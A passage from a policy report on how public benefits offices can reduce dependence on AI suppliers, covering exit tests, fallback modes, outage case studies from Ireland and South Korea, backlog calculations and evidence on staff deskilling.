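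General law gives European agencies some help. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to let customers switch providers, normally with at most two months' notice and a 30-day transition during which the service continues. From January 2027, the companies can't charge for switching. But the rules are lighter for custom-built services, and moving the data doesn't ensure that a prompt written for one model will work in another.

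### Four ways to arrange supply

Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Having one supplier meant one set of approvals and one product for staff to learn. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had to bring in a replacement.

GSA's own chatbot, GSAi, offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through one interface, so users can choose another model if one disappears. This works well for a chatbot because people read each answer and can rephrase a question. Switching models is harder in a claims system because each model needs its own tested prompts. The interface also becomes a single point of failure, like a shared cloud service.

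An agency can instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on computers it owns or rents. In 2024, France's digital directorate, DINUM, launched Albert, a service that runs open-weight models, including some from Meta and the French company Mistral, and offers them to other public bodies. The supplier cannot retire a model that the state has already downloaded. However, the state must provide the computers and the staff to run them, and must replace old models itself.

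Governments can also pay for models of their own. Poland's digital ministry funded PLLuM, a family of Polish-language models for public administration. A group of universities and research institutes published the models in 2025. Several are adapted from Meta's and Mistral's open-weight models, so Poland still depends on foreign companies for the next generation. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained their model, Apertus, from scratch and released it in September 2025 with the training code and details of the data.

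| Arrangement | Cost | Quality | Security | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | Cheapest to set up, with a risk of price rises | As good as that supplier's best model | One set of approvals, and one company to trust | Low |
| Several behind one interface | Extra testing and approval for each model | The agency can choose the best model for each task | More companies may handle the data | Good if one model goes, poor if the interface or cloud fails |
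| Open-weight model under the agency's control | High fixed costs, but little extra per claim | Usually below the best commercial models | Data can stay inside, but the agency does the protecting | High, as long as it keeps the computers and skills |
| Publicly built model | Highest, unless many agencies share it | Usually the weakest in general, though sometimes good in the national language | Outsiders can inspect more of how it was made | Highest, as long as the funding continues |

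Fixed costs are the main obstacle to running a model in-house. Suppose the example office rents two machines, one as a spare, at an invented price of £20 an hour each. They would cost about £350,000 a year before staff costs, compared with £104,000 for buying tokens at full price. The office would have to handle more than three times as many claims to break even. A shared national service like Albert makes more sense than dozens of small offices each renting their own machines.

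The quality gap is harder to measure. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is now a year old, and the gap changes with each release. The estimate also combines many kinds of test, including mathematics and programming, which have little to do with reading bank statements.

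For a benefits office, the useful measure is a model's error rate on the office's own closed claims. If an open-weight model got 6% of claims wrong and the commercial model got 5% wrong, caseworkers would see 100 more wrong recommendations a week with the open-weight model. If they caught 40% of those, about 60 more wrong decisions a week would reach claimants. The office might accept that for a few weeks in an emergency but not permanently. If the two error rates were the same, the commercial model's better general scores would be irrelevant.

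Open-weight models raise a political problem because many of the strongest come from Chinese companies. GSA exempts "fully open" models, whose developers publish the data and code as well as the parameters, from some of the requirements on foreign control that contractors must pass on to subcontractors. It does not exempt models whose developers publish only the parameters. The distinction is reasonable, since the parameters alone don't show what data a model was trained on.

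### The case for a single supplier

There are good reasons to buy from only a few suppliers. A large supplier can afford more security staff than any benefits office, and each additional supplier is another company to vet and another login to protect. A council with two technical staff may run one product well but struggle with three. Large buyers also get better prices. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, asked whether anyone would prefer 50 agencies to negotiate separately for similar services, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. GSA estimates that agencies can save 70% to 90% on tools they already use.

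Newbold's question is about having a single buyer, though. OneGov negotiates centrally with several competing AI companies, so a government can have a single buyer's bargaining power without depending on one supplier.

The case against a single supplier is that one fault, price rise or political dispute affects everything at once. Christopher Marcum, who helped develop M-25-22, made this argument in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* after Microsoft's email outage of November 2026. He wants to extend the memorandum's protections against lock-in to ordinary commercial software, with a preference for open standards and open-source products. Agencies could then move their email when a provider fails, and their own staff could help find the fault.

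Marcum admits that open source alone would not have prevented the outage. His example of PHP, an open-source language that most websites use, only partly supports his case. Several independent teams found serious flaws in it in 2026, and the project published a fix in October. But one of its developers had seen signs of a flaw in 2024, and the repair then stalled for months. Open-weight models gain even less from public scrutiny, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code.

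For most agencies, the sensible compromise is to use one supplier for daily work and keep a second one approved, connected and tested. This costs much less than running two full systems. Small agencies will need a central body to arrange this for them. The second supplier should use a different cloud if possible, and the agency should test both models on its closed claims to check that they don't make the same mistakes.

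### Policy made in contracts

Goodwin and Salem argue that buying AI lets an agency make policy with fewer checks than it faces when making a regulation, a problem that a better contract wouldn't fix. When a US agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments, and career officials do much of the work. Buying software involves fewer of these steps, and political appointees can control it more easily. As AI takes over more of a decision, they argue, the configuration an agency settles through procurement matters more than the written policy. They want Congress to restrict the most dangerous military uses by law, and the civil service to build more of its own AI.

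The argument applies to benefits as well as weapons. Suppose the example office's prompt contains the instruction "count regular payments from relatives as income", which is a rule about who gets money. If a supplier's engineer wrote it to make the test results look tidier, no elected politician approved it and no claimant had a chance to object.

Under the March draft of GSA's clause, an AI system could not have refused a government request because of its supplier's own policies. Whether companies may limit how the state uses their models is a large question to settle in a subparagraph of a purchasing clause. However, GSA held two rounds of public comment and changed a lot in response. It dropped an outright ban on foreign components and most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", although Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, still finds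 some of the wording alarming, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. This shows that procurement can involve the public when an agency chooses to, but GSA brought the clause into force before starting the formal process that would require public involvement.

An agency can't hold a consultation every time someone edits a prompt. But if it would have to consult on a rule before adding it to the caseworkers' manual, it should also consult before adding it to a prompt. It should publish the instructions that affect eligibility, except any that would help fraudsters, and keep control over changes to them.

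### An exit test, step by step

A public body cannot be sure that its contract terms and second supplier will let it switch until it has tried. An exit test is a trial move of a working service to another supplier, or to running without one. In the version below, the example office tries moving to another company's model while its current model keeps handling real claims.

1. Choose the event and write down the pass criteria. The hardest useful case is that the supplier vanishes on Monday morning without notice. Name someone who can stop the test.
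2. Have people who didn't build the original system set up the replacement, using only what the office has exported. They pass if they never need to contact the old supplier.
3. Adjust the prompts on a separate set of closed claims. If staff adjust them on the claims they will use for the test, the results will look too good.
4. Run the replacement on the 2,000 closed claims from the pre-launch trial. It passes if its error rate is at most two percentage points above the present model's, even allowing for chance, and if wrong refusals show no clear rise.
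5. Send it a busy day's work, say 3,000 claims. Suppliers often limit how much a new customer can use, and the replacement passes only if it finishes the same day.
6. Give caseworkers 100 seeded cases based on the new model's mistakes. They pass if their detection rate isn't clearly lower than before.
7. Run the replacement on 250 new claims alongside the present model, without letting it send letters or payments. It passes if it reads every file and attaches each recommendation to the right claimant.
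8. Shut the replacement down, confirm that its supplier has deleted the claimants' data, and record the hours, the cost and everything that went wrong.

Steps 2 to 5 have to fit into five working days, because the office can go only a week without a model. Security approval takes longer, so the office needs to have it already. Steps 6 and 7 can take longer than five days, and a good result leaves the office with less to check in a real emergency.

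Suppose the present model gets 100 of the 2,000 closed claims wrong, and the replacement gets 118 wrong. They share 60 of these errors. The replacement corrects the other 40 and makes 58 new ones. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 1 fewer error and 37 more per 2,000 claims. Even 37 more would raise the error rate by just under two percentage points, so the replacement passes on total errors.

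The replacement fails the test on refusals. It wrongly refuses 45 of the claimants, while the present model wrongly refuses 30. It corrects 12 of the old errors but adds 27 new ones. The increase is probably between 3 and 27, which is a clear rise. In a normal week the replacement would propose about 225 wrong refusals instead of 150. The office could still use it in an emergency if caseworkers decided every proposed refusal from scratch. Otherwise it should improve the prompts and test again on fresh claims, or try another model.

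Running all 2,000 claims costs £400, at 20p each. Most of the expense is staff time. The test is useful mainly because it can find a missing password or an undocumented setting before the office has to change supplier. The office should repeat it every year, and also when either supplier replaces its model.

### Laws on critical suppliers

Governments already regulate some companies because too many others depend on them. Most of these laws concern banks or cybersecurity, and they only partly cover companies that supply AI to governments.

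The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their suppliers, to plan for continuity, and to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The directive covers central government bodies, and local ones if a member state chooses. It also covers cloud companies, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT, but has no category for companies that supply AI models. A model sold over the internet may count as a cloud service, because the directive defines the term broadly. Even then, the duties are about security and incidents, so a supplier that gave notice and retired a model would not be breaking them.

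The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further, but applies only to finance. Since January 2025, banks and insurers have had to keep sufficiently tested exit plans for technology that supports critical functions. European regulators also directly supervise the technology companies they judge critical to the sector. Their first list, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but none that mainly sells AI models. A benefits office may gain a little from this supervision because it uses the same clouds as the banks, but the supervisors' job is to protect the financial system, not claimants.

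The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties" in finance. The Treasury can designate a company whose failure would threaten financial stability, and the financial regulators then oversee the services it provides to financial firms. The Treasury could not designate a company that supplied only public services, even one that supplied every benefits office in the country.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could reach somewhat further. As introduced in November 2025, it would regulate data centres and large IT management firms, and let regulators designate critical suppliers to operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies. Benefits offices do not count as such operators, so an AI supplier could be designated because a hospital relies on it, but not because a benefits office does.

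The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models. They have to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most powerful models, manage serious risks, but the Act does not require them to keep supplying their customers.

A bank in the EU has to plan and test how it would leave a critical technology supplier, while a benefits office using the same supplier usually doesn't have to. A government could close much of that gap without new legislation by making a successful exit test a condition of funding any AI component that a critical service relies on.

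## Designing the service to run without AI

Even if the example office passes its exit test, it has to keep the service going for the days before the replacement model is running. Claims still arrive at 10,000 a week, and caseworkers can decide only 3,500 a week by hand. The office needs several fallback modes, which are prepared ways of running the service without the failed AI component. One may not be enough, because whatever stops the model may also cut off access to files, logins or phones.

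### Five fallback modes

The modes below start with the one that keeps most of the normal service.

| Fallback mode | What the office needs in advance | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Second model from another supplier | Security approval, a working connection and tested prompts | Failure of a cloud or network that both models use, and mistakes that both models make |
| Older or smaller model on separate computers | A downloaded copy, a machine to run it and someone who knows how | Loss of the claimants' files |
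| Fixed rules | Tested, up-to-date rules, and facts such as income stored as data | Claims that depend on a doctor's letter or on judgement, and loss of the case database |
| Manual work on urgent cases only | A definition of "urgent" and staff who can decide a claim from scratch | Loss of files or logins, and more urgent claims than staff can decide |
| Paper and telephone | Printed forms, phones that don't need the office's network, a recent list of claimants and a way to pay them | High volumes, and outages that last for months |

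The office doesn't have to try these fallbacks in order. If its cloud company fails and the files disappear, a second model would have nothing to process, so the office should go straight to paper.

A second model may need more checking than the first. If caseworkers have to decide all its proposed refusals from scratch, as with the replacement in the exit test, they have time to review only 2,500 of the 7,000 proposed grants. Managers have to decide in advance whether the other 4,500 claimants wait for a review or are paid without one.

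Even if the smaller model is too weak to recommend decisions, it may still be able to find the income figures and dates in a file. If that cut the time for a manual decision from 30 minutes to 20, caseworkers could decide 5,250 claims a week. The model has to run on separate computers, because a machine rented from the office's usual cloud company would fail along with everything else the office runs there.

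Fixed rules are safest when they can grant a claim but never refuse one. For example, a rule could renew an award if tax records show the same income as last year and the claimant reports no change. If such rules settled 2,000 claims a week, the backlog would grow by 4,500 a week instead of 6,500. Anything the rules can't grant should go to a caseworker, because simple formulas can produce many false findings, as they did in Robodebt and when Michigan averaged wages.

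To work only on urgent cases, the office must be able to find them without AI. The claim form could ask whether the person has money for food and whether they face eviction. If 2,500 claims a week are urgent, deciding them takes 1,250 hours, which leaves time for 1,000 others. Staff also need to re-sort the waiting claims every week, because somebody who could manage for a fortnight may be desperate after a month.

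When an AI system fails, paper and telephone may be the only ways left to run the service, even though they are slow. In a newspaper column written after the outages of November 2026, Al-Aqidi argued that before governments use AI in public services, they should test what happens when it fails. She asked, among other things, whether a patient could still make an appointment if the booking system went offline, and whether someone wrongly rejected could reach a person with authority to reverse the decision. An office can test both by switching the system off for an afternoon and asking someone to phone.

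### What a second supplier adds

If a supplier's model works 99.5% of the time, it is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If two suppliers, each with this much downtime, fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 13 minutes a year.

Suppliers can also fail together, for example because they rent the same computers. Suppose that a share *s* of each supplier's downtime comes from events that stop both. The two are then down together for this share of the time:

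*su* + ((1 − *s*)*u*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If *s* is 10%, the result is 0.0005 + 0.00002, or about 4.6 hours a year. That is far less than 44 hours, but 21 times the 13 minutes expected if the suppliers failed independently.

Shared failures account for nearly all of the 4.6 hours. A third supplier exposed to the same events would save only about 11 minutes a year. Halving the time lost to shared failures, perhaps by running the second model on a different cloud, would save more than two hours.

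The 10% is an assumption, and customers have little information to check it against. ChatGPT and Claude were both down for about half an hour on 3 September 2026, which is more than twice the yearly overlap calculated for independent suppliers. One event is not enough to estimate *s*, but it is a good reason not to assume that *s* is zero.

Switching between models can also cause downtime. If the software that chooses the model works 99.9% of the time, it adds almost nine hours of downtime a year, more than the office loses when both suppliers fail at once. Switching by hand is worse. If the first supplier's 44 hours of downtime come as 40 short interruptions, and somebody takes half an hour to switch each time, the office loses up to 20 hours.

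A model can also be withdrawn for weeks. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, or 456 hours, because of a government order, so engineers could not restore it. Such events are too rare for a yearly average to mean much, and one government may have power over both suppliers. An office should instead plan for an outage of a given length, for example by assuming that the model disappears for a month and working out which of its fallback modes could last that long.

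### Records and queues outside the AI

A claim should survive the failure of any software that processes it. Lee, in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, imagines a bank's AI assistant stopping halfway through checking a customer's identity and a suspicious payment. If the only record of the conversation is inside the assistant, the customer has to start again. A benefits office can avoid this by handling each claim in the following order:

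1. The case database stores the claim and its documents, with a number and the date of arrival, before any of it goes to the model.
2. The claimant then receives the number, which shows that the office has the claim even if the model is down.
3. The number joins a queue and stays there until the database holds a decision.
4. The software saves each recommendation in the database, with the time and the model's version.
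5. Before paying, the software checks whether the office has already paid under that number. Otherwise a connection that drops at the wrong moment could lead to two payments.

The office should also calculate awards from the date a claim arrives, so that an outage may delay payment but won't reduce what the office owes the claimant.

The queue should run separately from the application that contains the model. If the application's supplier also keeps the queue, a service that loses the supplier also loses its list of people waiting.

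### Automatic cut-off

Software that calls a model needs to know when to give up. Engineers call the usual solution a circuit breaker, after the device that cuts the power when a wire overheats. In the example office it could work like this:

1. The software waits at most 60 seconds for an answer. Without a time limit it could wait all day, and staff would just think the system was slow.
2. It tries once more after a short pause of random length, so that thousands of claims don't all return at the same moment.
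3. After three failures in a row on different claims, it stops sending claims to the model. Repeated failures on one claim probably mean a damaged file, which should go to a caseworker.
4. It alerts a manager, and new claims go to the fallback mode that the office has chosen for this failure.
5. Every five minutes it sends the model an invented claim. After ten good answers in a row, a manager can let real claims back in.

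The threshold for the cut-off can be low, such as three failed requests in a row. If the model normally fails on one request in 200, and the failures are unrelated, three in a row should happen by chance about once in 8 million requests, or roughly once in 15 years at 10,000 claims a week. The cut-off also helps the supplier recover, because a service that has just restarted can fail again under the backlog of requests, as Microsoft's email servers did in November 2026.

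This switch will never trip if the model answers quickly but wrongly. The office therefore needs a second cut-off based on accuracy, which it can measure with its weekly run of 2,000 closed claims. The current model gets about 100 of them wrong, so the software could automatically stop using it if the number reaches 130.

A week is a long time to wait for that warning, so the office could also run a random 200 of the 2,000 claims every working night. This would cost £40 a night, whereas running all 2,000 would cost as much as processing the office's real claims. At the usual error rate of 5%, about ten of the 200 should be wrong. If the software cuts the model off when 20 are wrong, it will do so by mistake less than once a year. This check would nearly always catch a jump in the error rate to 15% on the first night. It would catch a rise to 8% on only about one night in five, so the office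 still needs the weekly run.

Counting live refusals does little to help staff notice a rise in wrong ones. The model recommends about 600 refusals a day, and that number can vary by 60 in either direction by chance, while a doubling of wrong refusals would add only about 30.

### Safe defaults

In a benefits office, some actions take effect on a set date even if nobody has made a decision. A safe default is what the software does to a case when the decision isn't ready in time. Someone has to choose that default for each kind of case before an outage.

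For an existing award due for review, the safe default is to keep paying. Suppose that 2,000 awards of £100 a week come up for review every week, and 5% of them should end. In a two-week outage, the office would pay 200 people who no longer qualify. The first 100 would get two extra payments and the other 100 would get one, so the cost would be at most £30,000. If payments stopped by default, 3,800 eligible people would lose their money.

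The office should decide in advance whether it will ask claimants to repay the £30,000. Those who reported their circumstances honestly did nothing wrong, and a sudden debt could hurt them more than the overpayment helped.

Continuing as before isn't always safe. Debt collection and penalties should pause, because carrying on could take money from somebody whose objection is still waiting in the queue. New claimants have no payment to continue, so the office could offer them a small advance, although this becomes a debt if the claim fails.

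Software must also not treat a missing AI result as a sign that nothing is wrong. DWP uses AI to pick out vulnerable claimants from thousands of letters a day. If a system like that fails, a person has to read the letters, and filing them as though the AI had found nothing worrying would be dangerous. The wrong zeros in Allegheny County's screening tool were a fault of this kind.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

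The best evidence on working without computers comes from public bodies that lost the use of nearly all of them. On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted systems at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, and demanded a ransom. The incident did not involve AI. The HSE switched off its whole network to contain the attack, so staff also lost systems that the criminals hadn't touched. Patient records, laboratory systems, payroll, email and networked phones all stopped, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE commissioned.

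Services that still used paper coped best. *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups with 36 staff, one of whom described the effect on services with few computers as "negligible". Hospital and maternity staff who depended on electronic records had a much harder time. Their backups held only the last 7 to 15 days of basic patient data, which soon became useless. Many had never kept records on paper and had to learn from more experienced colleagues.

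After a cyberattack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), all five public radiotherapy centres stopped treating patients. Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues (2022) report in *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* that 513 people were partway through treatment and that the centres had no list of them. The HSE used the national media to ask patients to ring new phone lines. Staff asked callers how many sessions they had received and searched confidential waste bins for patients' paperwork.

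The centres recovered fairly quickly because they knew whom to treat first. They adapted a ranking made for the Covid-19 pandemic, which prioritised patients whose cancers were most sensitive to a gap in treatment. Private hospitals took emergencies. All five centres were treating patients again by 30 May, although they were still at half capacity in early June. It took four months to restore consistent access to scans.

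Flavin and colleagues advise departments to keep details of current patients, along with their procedures, on a separate computer. Every night, a benefits office could copy a short list of everyone it is paying, with the amount, the bank account, the next payment date and a phone number. It should add the open claims, with the urgent ones marked. Thieves could use this list, so the office has to encrypt it and control who can open it.

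The HSE had no such ranking for its computers. PwC found that staff had to work out during the crisis which applications existed, what each one depended on and which to restore first. Technical priorities drove the work for the first week, and the HSE didn't formally put the systems needed for patient care first until day 11. Some applications that managers had listed as restored still didn't work. One stayed blocked because the login systems it relied on were down, and fixing that took more than two weeks. A dependency map would have shown in advance that the application needed those login systems.

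Makeshift methods also caused mistakes. Staff used whiteboards, personal email and runners who carried test results between departments. One surgeon asked where a patient was, although the operation had already taken place.

About half of the HSE's applications were back after a month. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, 1,075 of 1,087 were working. The criminals had released the decryption key within a week, and PwC thinks recovery from backups without it would very likely have taken considerably longer.

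The HSE never recovered some of its data after the attack. The attack cost it €51 million in 2021, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). That figure excludes the time staff spent keeping paper records and later entering them into its computers, which the HSE couldn't quantify.

### The fire in South Korea's data centre

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at the South Korean government's main data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It directly damaged 96 systems, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*, but hundreds of others in the same building also stopped. Officials first put the total at 647. The government worked from an incomplete list of affected systems for almost two weeks, until officials corrected the total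 to 709, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

The fire disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards, cremation bookings and the state procurement system. Civil servants lost their email and switched to private messaging apps. They also permanently lost the files on their shared drive because it had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

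Officials first expected to restore the 96 damaged systems in about two weeks. A day later they said it could take up to a month (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). The last of the 709 systems that had gone offline came back after 95 days.

The government had at least graded its systems by importance. After three weeks, 77.5% of the top grade were running, compared with about 40% of the lowest, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. But nine of the 40 most important systems were still down. After a fire like this, the example office would far exceed its one-day limit for losing its claimants' files, unless it kept a copy in another building and had practised using it.

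Korea's disease control agency found a fallback that worked when its reporting system was down for a month. The agency took the most urgent notifications through an existing telephone hotline, and within a day local health centres were reporting other diseases on a commercial web form with only the essential questions. Staff later compared the totals for 21 diseases. The form had collected 3,913 cases, and the official records eventually held 4,098. Cases that laboratories confirmed later probably explain part of the gap.

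Counting cases is much easier than paying benefits, and the agency could leave names off the form. A benefits office needs names and bank details, so it should prepare a secure form in advance. The agency's decision to ask only the essential questions is still worth copying. A two-page emergency claim form would be quicker to fill in and to type up afterwards.

### Returning to normal

When a model is restored after an outage, the office has to check it before using it for all claims. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General, Irish hospitals where the attackers had been active restored their systems in three stages. They started with internal systems without internet access, then added some specific internet connections, and finally returned to normal use. A security company checked each hospital's systems for traces of the attackers before those systems rejoined the network.

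Work done during the outage needs checking too. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes an American radiotherapy department that planned some treatments on a temporary system. When the original system returned, staff checked those plans again on it. For the example office, a careful return would go as follows:

1. Find out why the model stopped and whether its version has changed.
2. Run it on the 2,000 closed claims and compare the results with the last good run.
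3. Type in the decisions that caseworkers made on paper, so that the software doesn't decide or pay the same claim twice.
4. Give the model a tenth of the new claims for a day, then half, then all of them. Go back a step if its errors rise.
5. Release the waiting claims at the pace at which caseworkers can review them. The model could probably produce 13,000 recommendations overnight, which would put caseworkers under pressure to approve them just as fast.
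6. Have other caseworkers decide a sample of the outage decisions again, because tired people working with unfamiliar forms make mistakes.

### Clearing the backlog

Suppose the model is gone for two weeks. The office receives 20,000 claims and decides 7,000, so 13,000 people are waiting when it returns. The time needed to clear them depends on how many hours are left over once caseworkers have reviewed each week's new claims:

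weeks to clear = hours needed for the waiting claims ÷ spare hours a week

| | 6-minute reviews | 10-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing 10,000 new claims | 1,000 hours a week | 1,667 hours a week |
| Spare time, out of 1,750 hours | 750 hours a week | 83 hours a week |
| Reviewing the 13,000 waiting claims | 1,300 hours | 2,167 hours |
| Time to clear them | Under 2 weeks | 26 weeks |
| The same, if staff also spend 5 minutes typing in each of 7,000 paper decisions | 2.5 weeks | 33 weeks |

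After a two-week outage, spending four extra minutes on each review lengthens the recovery from less than two weeks to half a year.

These figures leave out the time needed to decide claims again after overrides, which is 148 hours a week at the earlier figure of 295 overrides. With those hours included, the backlog lasts about two and a half weeks at six minutes a review, without the typing. At ten minutes a review, the office is already short of time in a normal week, so the backlog never clears.

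The more protective arrangement described earlier, in which caseworkers decide every proposed refusal from scratch, has the same problem. It uses all 1,750 hours. If the office stopped checking automatic grants and spent those 50 hours on the backlog, clearing it would take about 44 weeks.

Who waits longest depends on the order in which caseworkers take claims. If each review takes ten minutes and they do no other work, they can handle 10,500 claims a week. If they take the oldest first, a claim that arrives when the model returns waits about nine days, and the wait shrinks slowly over the following 26 weeks. If they keep up with new claims and work on old ones only in their spare hours, new claims aren't delayed, but some people in the backlog wait up to an extra half-year. Taking the oldest first is fairer, as long as urgent claims can still go ahead of the others. Managers may prefer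 to put new claims first because the average time for those claims then looks normal again immediately.

Managers can also clear the backlog by cutting reviews from ten minutes to six. If that lowered the detection rate from 40% to 20%, the office would send out about 300 more wrong decisions while it caught up.

Unplanned overtime can also provide the hours. Irish radiotherapy staff, who normally work Monday to Friday, treated patients every weekend for several weeks, and one participant in Moore and colleagues' study described days of more than 16 hours. Staff found the stress worse than the cumulative effect of the pandemic. People can work like this for a few weeks in an emergency, but clearing a 26-week backlog requires more staff.

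Suppose the example office had 60 caseworkers instead of 50, all able to decide a claim without AI. During the outage they would decide 4,200 claims a week, so 11,600 claims would be waiting when it ended. After that, with ten-minute reviews, they would have 433 spare hours a week and would clear the backlog in four and a half weeks instead of 26.

At £40,000 each, the ten extra caseworkers cost £400,000 a year, nearly four times what the office pays for the AI at full price. In ordinary weeks they can decide claims again after an override, spend longer on thick medical files and check a sample of finished decisions. Without that work, they would be expensive insurance against an outage that may never happen. If the office cuts these posts because the AI has made it faster, its reviews will get worse immediately, and it won't find out how slowly it recovers until the model is next unavailable.

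## Keeping staff able to work without AI

In its outage plans, the example office assumes that a caseworker can decide a claim from scratch in 30 minutes. That may have been true when caseworkers did this all day. After two years of checking AI recommendations, some of them will be slower, and those who joined later may never have decided a claim alone.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and people monitored them. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think people are unreliable. Operators keep the tasks that were too hard to automate, and must also notice when the machine goes wrong and take over from it. They need skills that come from doing the work, but the machine now does most of it, so experienced operators who have only been monitoring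 may have lost those skills. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

The argument applies to both of a caseworker's jobs, which are reviewing the AI's recommendations and making decisions herself when it fails. To review a recommendation, she has to know what a right decision looks like, and she learned that by making decisions. Unlike a plant operator, who may have only seconds to act, she can look up a rule or ask a colleague. Lost skill in a benefits office will probably show first as slower work, and then as mistakes if managers push for the old speed.

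### Doctors who had used AI

The most discussed evidence on deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, comes from colonoscopy. In this examination a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on only some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

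The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study doesn't show that the AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Even with the AI on, they found an adenoma in only 25.3% of examinations, below the earlier unaided rate. A change in patients or workload could explain this, but so could a large loss of skill.

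*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the further objection that the number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the examination. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals keep the ability to work without AI, and they recommended scheduled practice with the AI switched off. Three of the study's researchers replied in the same correspondence that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

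A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), researchers who ran a long Japanese study also report no evidence of deskilling, but urge caution about their own result.

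The Norwegian and Polish findings could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' unaided work gets worse while they are using AI for other patients, and recovers once the AI is removed. The trial was also too small to rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points among experienced doctors. For a benefits office, the timing matters most. The example office has set a limit of one week for going without its model, but each phase of the trial lasted for months, so its averages could hide a bad first week.

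### Pilots who had used autopilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the controls reasonably well, even though only two ever practised with all the automation off.

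The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks. Without the navigation computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

The researchers also made an altimeter show the wrong height and secretly disabled the automatic warning. All 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. Caseworkers could similarly sense that a recommendation is odd but approve it because they no longer know how to check it.

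Casner and colleagues have no test results from before the pilots used automation, so they can't say how much skill each pilot had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that people may keep a skill by following closely what the machine does. This finding is tentative because the study had only 16 pilots and no random assignment.

Manual flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul crews, who make few flights a month, did worse than short-haul crews, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. An office therefore shouldn't assume that its longest-serving caseworkers are the best people to take over when AI is unavailable, particularly if they now manage other people.

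### Skills that new staff never learn

The term *deskilling* applies only to people who once had the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that this loss is comparatively easy to detect, because earlier assessments exist, and in principle easy to repair by restoring the practice. A caseworker who has always worked with recommendations has no earlier results to compare, and a refresher course won't help her because she never learned to work without them. Bainbridge worried about this in 1983, when most of the people monitoring automated plants were former manual operators. Their successors would never have run a plant by hand.

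The evidence from office work is thin, but some of it concerns a similar job. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of AI in recruitment, recruiters described losing skill in evaluating applicants, and some junior recruiters feared they couldn't do parts of the job without AI. Another participant reported learning from AI because it explained why a formula didn't work. These interviews record what recruiters believe about their own skills, which nobody tested.

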